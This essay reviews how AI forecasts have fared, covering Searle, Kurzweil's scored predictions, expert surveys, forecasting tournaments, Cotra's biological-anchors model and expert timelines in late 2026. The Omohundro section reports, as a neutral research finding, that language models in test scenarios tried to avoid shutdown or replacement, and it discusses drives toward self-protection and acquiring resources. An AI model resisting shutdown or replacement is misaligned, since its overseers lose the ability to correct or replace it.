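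Searle imagined himself in a room, following written instructions for answering questions in Chinese, a language he did not know. His answers might pass for those of a Chinese speaker, but he would understand none of them. He argued that a computer running a program is in the same position. This argument sets no limit on what a computer can do, so Armstrong and colleagues looked for predictions in the intuitions behind it and found three: that philosophical progress on the difference between manipulating symbols and understanding them may help people design better AI, that the symbolic AI of the time would fail, and that a project using brain-like components would be more likely to succeed than one using a standard computer.

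They judged the first two correct because the field had moved away from symbolic AI. That shift supports only the claim that symbolic AI would fail, since better training methods, more data and faster computers contributed far more to later progress than philosophy did. They thought it too early to judge the claim about components. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (Hubert and his brother Stuart, an engineer) describe a long rivalry between researchers who built AI from symbols and logic and others who simulated interacting neurons and relied on learning and statistics. The second group has largely won. This supports Searle less than it seems to, because the group's networks are simulations that run on digital chips, and Searle held that simulating a brain is not enough for understanding. His view has failed if read as a prediction about which machines would first match human conversation. His claim that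 such machines understand nothing is still hard to test.

### Scoring Kurzweil

Kurzweil, an inventor and entrepreneur who had worked on speech and text recognition, made predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He supported them with a "Law of Accelerating Returns", which puts evolution, technology and computing on one accelerating curve. Armstrong and colleagues found that the law does badly on the counterfactual check, because a meteor could have delayed evolution by millions of years and a second, deadlier Black Death could have held back technology. They could find no evolutionary biologist or cosmologist who endorsed the law, and they suggest reading it as a "literary device". The narrower claim that computing will keep improving exponentially passes for the same reasons as Moore's law.

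Kurzweil's predictions had dates, so other people could score them. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong describes first rating ten of the predictions for 2009 himself and finding five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one impossible to classify. For a larger test, he and his colleagues divided the predictions into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers, who assessed them in random order. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011. The volunteers made 531 assessments: 146 true, 82 weakly true, 73 weakly false, 172 false and 58 undecided. One volunteer scored all 172 statements, supplying almost a third of the assessments, but giving each volunteer equal weight hardly changed the result.

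In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers, who made 3,078 assessments.

| Year predicted | Assessors | True or weakly true | False or weakly false | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 46% | 11% |
| 2009 | Volunteers from the website Youtopia | 30% | 57% | 13% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 65% | 10% |

The Youtopia assessments were neither blinded nor randomised, so the article's authors gave them less weight.

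Kurzweil gave his predictions for 2009 scores of 102 out of 108 (94%) and 127 out of 147 (86%), and added that even the wrong ones "were not all wrong". He had an interest in a good result because, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, his ventures depended on the credibility of his vision. These included a university that charged $15,000 for a nine-day executive course.

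But self-interest may not explain the whole gap, because the score depends heavily on how someone divides and reads the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's volunteers scored this as two statements, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. A stricter reader, who required every part of a prediction to be right, thought Armstrong's early sample deserved a score of 10–20% instead of about 50%.

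Nobody knows what score an ordinary forecaster would have achieved. Armstrong and colleagues called 42% impressive because many of the predictions were specific, but they admitted this was a subjective impression. In *futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu gave the physicist Michio Kaku only 3%, though he was a different scorer judging different claims. One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested asking non-experts in advance which of a forecaster's predictions they agreed with, then comparing the results. Another remembered doing something similar in high school, marking agreement or disagreement in the margins of Kurzweil's book.

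The lower score for 2019 is unsurprising for a forecast made twice as far ahead, though the volunteers also had no two-year allowance this time. The five statements they unanimously called false all concerned virtual reality or three-dimensional communication. They gave their highest ratings to the predictions that an underclass would still exist and that privacy would remain a political issue despite strong encryption. A commenter in 2020 observed that Kurzweil had done better on software than on hardware or biology, and that speech recognition and translation apps had only recently reached the level he described. Armstrong suspected that most people's predictions from 1999 would have done much worse.

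Armstrong and colleagues concluded from the 2009 results that Kurzweil's model deserved more trust than his judgement, since his generous self-scoring suggested that he learned little from feedback. But the model and the judgement are hard to separate, because exponential growth in computing does not imply intelligent roads or widespread virtual reality. Kurzweil also had to judge what people would build and buy, so his successes and failures partly reflect that judgement.

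### Omohundro's chess computer

Omohundro argued that an AI designed only to play chess well could come to improve itself, protect itself and acquire resources, because each of these would help it win. Armstrong and colleagues considered it almost certainly true that AIs could develop such drives, but they separated this weak claim from the strong claim that AIs very probably would. The strong claim relies on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which implies that an agent can lose out predictably if its choices do not maximise some consistent measure of value, called a utility function. But most humans lose very little this way in practice, and an AI may too. It may also see dangers in becoming a single-minded maximiser. Many people also decline to seek power or improve themselves, so the strong claim needs a reason to expect AIs to be different. Since 2024, experimenters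 have seen language models try to avoid shutdown or replacement while pursuing a task, usually in scenarios designed to elicit this behaviour. These results support the weak claim, but the strong one is still open, partly because today's models learn from human writing and do not start with one simple goal like winning at chess. The article suggests that designers use Omohundro's agent as a simplified model and explain how their own system differs from it, which is still sensible advice.

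### From five cases to experts in general

Armstrong and Ó hÉigeartaigh conclude that all the predictors were overconfident and that models did better than expert intuition. Five cases are weak evidence for either claim. Most of these predictors gave no probabilities, so the charge of overconfidence rests largely on their tone. Only Kurzweil made enough checkable predictions to score, and his model is hard to separate from his intuition.

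The authors also chose the cases because they were famous. A prediction may become famous because it failed spectacularly or because it defied the experts and proved right, while a cautious forecast that proves roughly correct attracts less attention. Dreyfus's success is therefore weak evidence of how often outsiders beat experts. To find out, someone would have to score the predictions of the other outsiders who wrote about AI in the 1960s, including those now forgotten.

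Tetlock's research on political forecasting is better suited to such questions because it covered about 300 experts, enough to reveal a pattern that no set of five cases could. Most of the experts did no better than random guessing, but some did significantly better, according to The Brooklyn Rail's *Having a Crystal Ball* (2015).

The cases show that experts with excellent credentials and a careful plan can still be badly wrong, and that an outsider who argues poorly about AI's limits can still argue well about the obstacles it faces. The verdict on a prediction also depends heavily on when it is judged. In 1975, a judge would probably have rated Dreyfus well above the Dartmouth organisers on whether digital computers could ever use language. By 2026, the organisers had proved closer to right on that question, though they were still wrong about how long it would take.

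## How later surveys and forecasts have fared

The 95 predictions came from people who had chosen to publish a date, and the five cases from people who had become famous. A survey avoids much of this selection effect because the researcher picks the experts before asking all of them. Since 2012, forecasters have also given explicit probabilities for events that have now happened, so others can score their forecasts.

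### Surveys of AI researchers

The earliest of these surveys, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), dates from about the time of the chapter. Its median respondent gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) adds that AGI researchers gave the shortest timelines, as they did in the corrected version of Armstrong's data.

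In 2016, Katja Grace and her colleagues began a larger series of surveys by writing to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. They asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017).

| Round | Replies | Response rate | Date with a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
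| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 |

The dates in the table depend partly on how the analysts processed the answers. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The analysts fitted a curve to each person's answers and then combined the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgement calls. For example, some later papers give 2061 for the 2016 survey and others give 2058.

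Collections of published statements overrepresent people who are eager to forecast. Inviting every author to a survey avoids this, but people can still decline to answer. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys, Grace says the team guarded against this by saying in the invitation only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, paying respondents, and sending many reminders. In 2023, about 95% of those who answered one question reached the end, so few people quit out of disapproval. The team also looked up non-respondents and found that people who had done their undergraduate study in Asia were somewhat less likely to reply. This group tended to expect human-level AI sooner, so their lower response rate made the combined date slightly too late.

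These precautions can't correct for the tendency of optimists to become AI researchers, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists among the weaknesses of expert surveys.

The combined date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The obvious explanation is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT between those two surveys, although the 2023 survey also invited authors from four more venues. Forecasts on the public website Metaculus moved 22 years earlier over a longer period. According to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), their median date for the first general AI system was 2055 in January 2022 and 2033 in June 2025. The next survey of researchers, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, continued in the same direction and is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

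These results suggest neither that experts always answer "twenty years" nor that they are steadily learning. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang and colleagues (2022) surveyed people in 2019 who had also answered in 2016. Their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, so the expected wait had grown from 46 years to 57. Chance could explain some of that if few people replied twice. The field as a whole had not become more pessimistic, since new respondents in 2019 gave 2060, though for a slightly easier target.

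The wording of the question matters more than any of these shifts. The 2023 survey asked some people when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans, and asked others when every *occupation* would become fully automatable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports forecasts of a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should not be much later than the first, yet it is 69 years later. *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a commentary on the results, suggests that respondents may have read "task" as a self-contained piece of work and thought that jobs involve much more than such tasks.

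The gap between the two answers supports Armstrong and Sotala's suspicion that many experts have no model behind their dates. Someone who had worked out what stood between current AI and full automation would give similar answers to both questions. Comparisons between survey rounds are safer because the wording stayed the same. The date for occupations also moved earlier between rounds, from 2164 to 2116. Grace sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. She values them mainly as evidence of what researchers believe, including how many take the risks of AI seriously.

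### Forecasts that met their deadlines

Surveys of experts' beliefs do not establish whether those beliefs are right. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested experts' accuracy on shorter-term questions. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 people forecast events related to AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were specialists in one of these subjects, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records at predicting world events.

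By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four were about what AI could do, and on these both groups had underestimated progress. The table shows the probabilities they had assigned to the actual results, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
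| Score on MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The AI specialists gave the actual results between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters, which suggests that expertise helped, but the climate questions make that less certain. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the real figure was $7.50. Specialists were also further off on how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. In both fields the specialists expected faster progress than the generalists, but this brought them closer to the truth only in AI. Enthusiasm for their own subject would produce the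 same pattern without any special insight. The four AI results are also closely related, since they all came from the same burst of progress in language models.

Over all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Members of the educated public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. This is evidence that experts can predict better than non-experts, at least over a few years. However, tournament participants also had incentives to be accurate and months to argue with one another.

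Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat the trend rule. This fits the research on simple algorithms that Armstrong and Ó hÉigeartaigh relied on. The choice of questions favored the rules somewhat, because many concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

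The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, has surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month since 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, one of the panellists, compared some of its forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and experts somewhat less. The leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd himself predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. AI had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

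Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and had argued publicly for short timelines. But the scores and revenues are easy to check, and Todd also reports that most panellists correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. The forecasts that were too low were about what AI can do and how much companies earn from it.

Mathematics produced the largest misses. In the 2024 survey of researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. The expert panel came closer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve one by 2040. But a quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter only 30%, which illustrates how hard it is to choose between experts. OpenAI announced a solution to one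 of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and Alpöge announced his computer-checked proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

Most of the failed predictions in Armstrong's database expected too much too soon, while most of the recent failures expected progress to be slower than it was. The argument from missing feedback is consistent with both kinds of error. Someone who responded to the old failures by adding decades to an expert's date would have done badly after 2022.

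### Biological anchors as a test of models

Armstrong and colleagues thought the best predictions would come from models that break the problem into parts. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), published a well-known model of this kind. It estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution.

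The model compares two quantities. One is the amount of computation needed to train such a system. Cotra estimated this from several "biological anchors", including the computation that a human brain performs and the total performed by animal brains over the whole of evolution, and weighted them by plausibility. The other is the amount of computation that developers can use. It grows as they spend more money, as chips become cheaper, and as better algorithms get more out of each operation. If the combined growth rate is constant, the wait is

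years = log(computation needed ÷ computation available) ÷ log(yearly growth factor).

GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. If transformative AI needs 10³⁵, a trillion times as many, reaching it would take about 22 years with effective computation growing 3.6-fold a year, or about 12 years with 10.7-fold growth. Cotra's full model spread its probability over several requirements, some of them much larger, and its median was around 2050.

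Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which draws on a later assessment by John Crox, finds that Cotra's model came close on spending and the price of computation. Its main error was to expect better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, when they made it about three times as efficient. When Crox put measured growth rates into a 2023 successor to the model, the successor's date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

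Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a paper about image recognition, which found that the computation needed for a fixed result halved every sixteen months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. She then lowered this rate because she expected progress to be harder on a broad task than on a narrow benchmark. The paper's rate was already too low, and her adjustment increased the error. She had written that she had done "very little research" on this part of the model.

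In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her probability of transformative AI to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her median moved from 2050 to 2040, as Stein-Perlman (2022) reports in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. Her reasons included surprisingly fast progress and a lower bar for what would count as transformative. The researchers surveyed that same summer gave 2060 for a more demanding target.

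It is too early to say which date was better, because nobody yet knows when such AI will arrive. Cotra's model has still worked as Armstrong and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted a model to, because critics could identify the weak part and others could then replace it and keep the rest. A survey answer of 2060 can't be corrected in this way. The weak part was the figure for algorithms. One critic, writing as Nostalgebraist, noted how little research lay behind it, and Marius Hobbhahn guessed in advance that it was too low.

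The model's author was still overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as those now common. Hobbhahn blamed this partly on its use of single values for important quantities that should have been ranges. Breaking a forecast into parts can make it look more certain than its weakest input justifies.

### Opinion in November 2026

Experts still disagree widely, partly because they are predicting different things. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has been unusually consistent. Lifeboat Foundation's *Google AI Chief Says There’s a 50% Chance We’ll Hit AGI* traces his public forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 to a blog post at the end of 2011, about when Armstrong and Sotala were assembling their evidence against such dates. Legg provisionally raised his estimate to 65% for "Minimal AGI" before 2028 on 25 November 2026, according to Digg's *Shane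 Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*.

Legg's new forecast is much bolder than his old one, because in 2011 he gave a 50% chance to a period of about sixteen years and now he gives 65% to a period of thirteen months. The target is "minimal AGI", which, as The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* explains, can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. The article adds that Legg expects "full AGI", which would also match exceptional human achievements, three to six years later. If minimal AGI arrives on time, Legg will have made one of the best long-range forecasts in the field, but so many forecasters have named different years that one of them was likely to be close.

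Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, shortened his timeline much more in 2026. Earlier in the year he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, he expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. They had just seen an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, that Anthropic's progress was about twice its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

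The researcher Ege Erdil is more cautious. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. Legg's date for minimal AGI is compatible with Erdil's date for full automation, but Erdil's 20% is much harder to reconcile with Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027. The two sides have seen the same benchmarks but disagree about how far success on them will carry over to the rest of research and the economy.

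The expert panel gave later dates, although it answered in April and May, before the autumn's results in mathematics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date for that agreement was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. After allowing for the 20% chance of no such agreement this century, the experts' figures imply even odds of it by the later 2050s.

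### Shanteau's list, fourteen years later

In 2012, nearly all the task characteristics on Shanteau's list suggested that people would be poor at predicting when human-level AI would arrive. Forecasters now also predict AI benchmark scores months ahead, a task with many more of the characteristics that Shanteau linked to good expert performance.

| Characteristic | Benchmark scores a year ahead | Date of human-level AI |
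|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Good: arrives within months | Poor: still none |
| Repetition | Good: new models appear constantly | Poor: it happens once |
| Objective analysis | Good: tests produce numbers | Better: there are capable machines to measure, but no agreed test of arrival |
| Decomposition | Good: each skill has its own trend | Better: others can check the parts of a model |
| Decision aids | Good: trend data and simple rules | Better, but someone must still choose the threshold |
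| Predictability | Mixed: the pace increased after 2024 | Poor |
| Stability of what the expert judges | Poor: methods keep changing | Poor |
| Agreement about the evidence | Mixed | Poor: experts dispute what benchmarks imply |

The rows on expected errors and on judging things or behaviour are much as they were.

Forecasters don't always learn quickly from feedback. METR measures the length of the software tasks an AI can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they take a human expert. On 20 April 2026 the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the panel's experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Less than three weeks later a model reached 3.1 hours. By then, most of the panellists had already seen AI exceed several of their earlier forecasts. Todd, however, thinks his forecasts improved after 2025, once he had seen that the faster trend was continuing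 and had stopped expecting scores to rise in equal steps.

Skill at short-range forecasting may also fail to carry over to long-range forecasting. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the questions resolved so far had almost no correlation with their views on the risks of catastrophe by 2100. Those risks are a different subject from the date of human-level AI, but this is the closest available test of whether a good short-range record shows whom to trust about the distant future. The tournament's next questions come due in 2030. One, which depends on a single expert's judgement, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Specialists gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.
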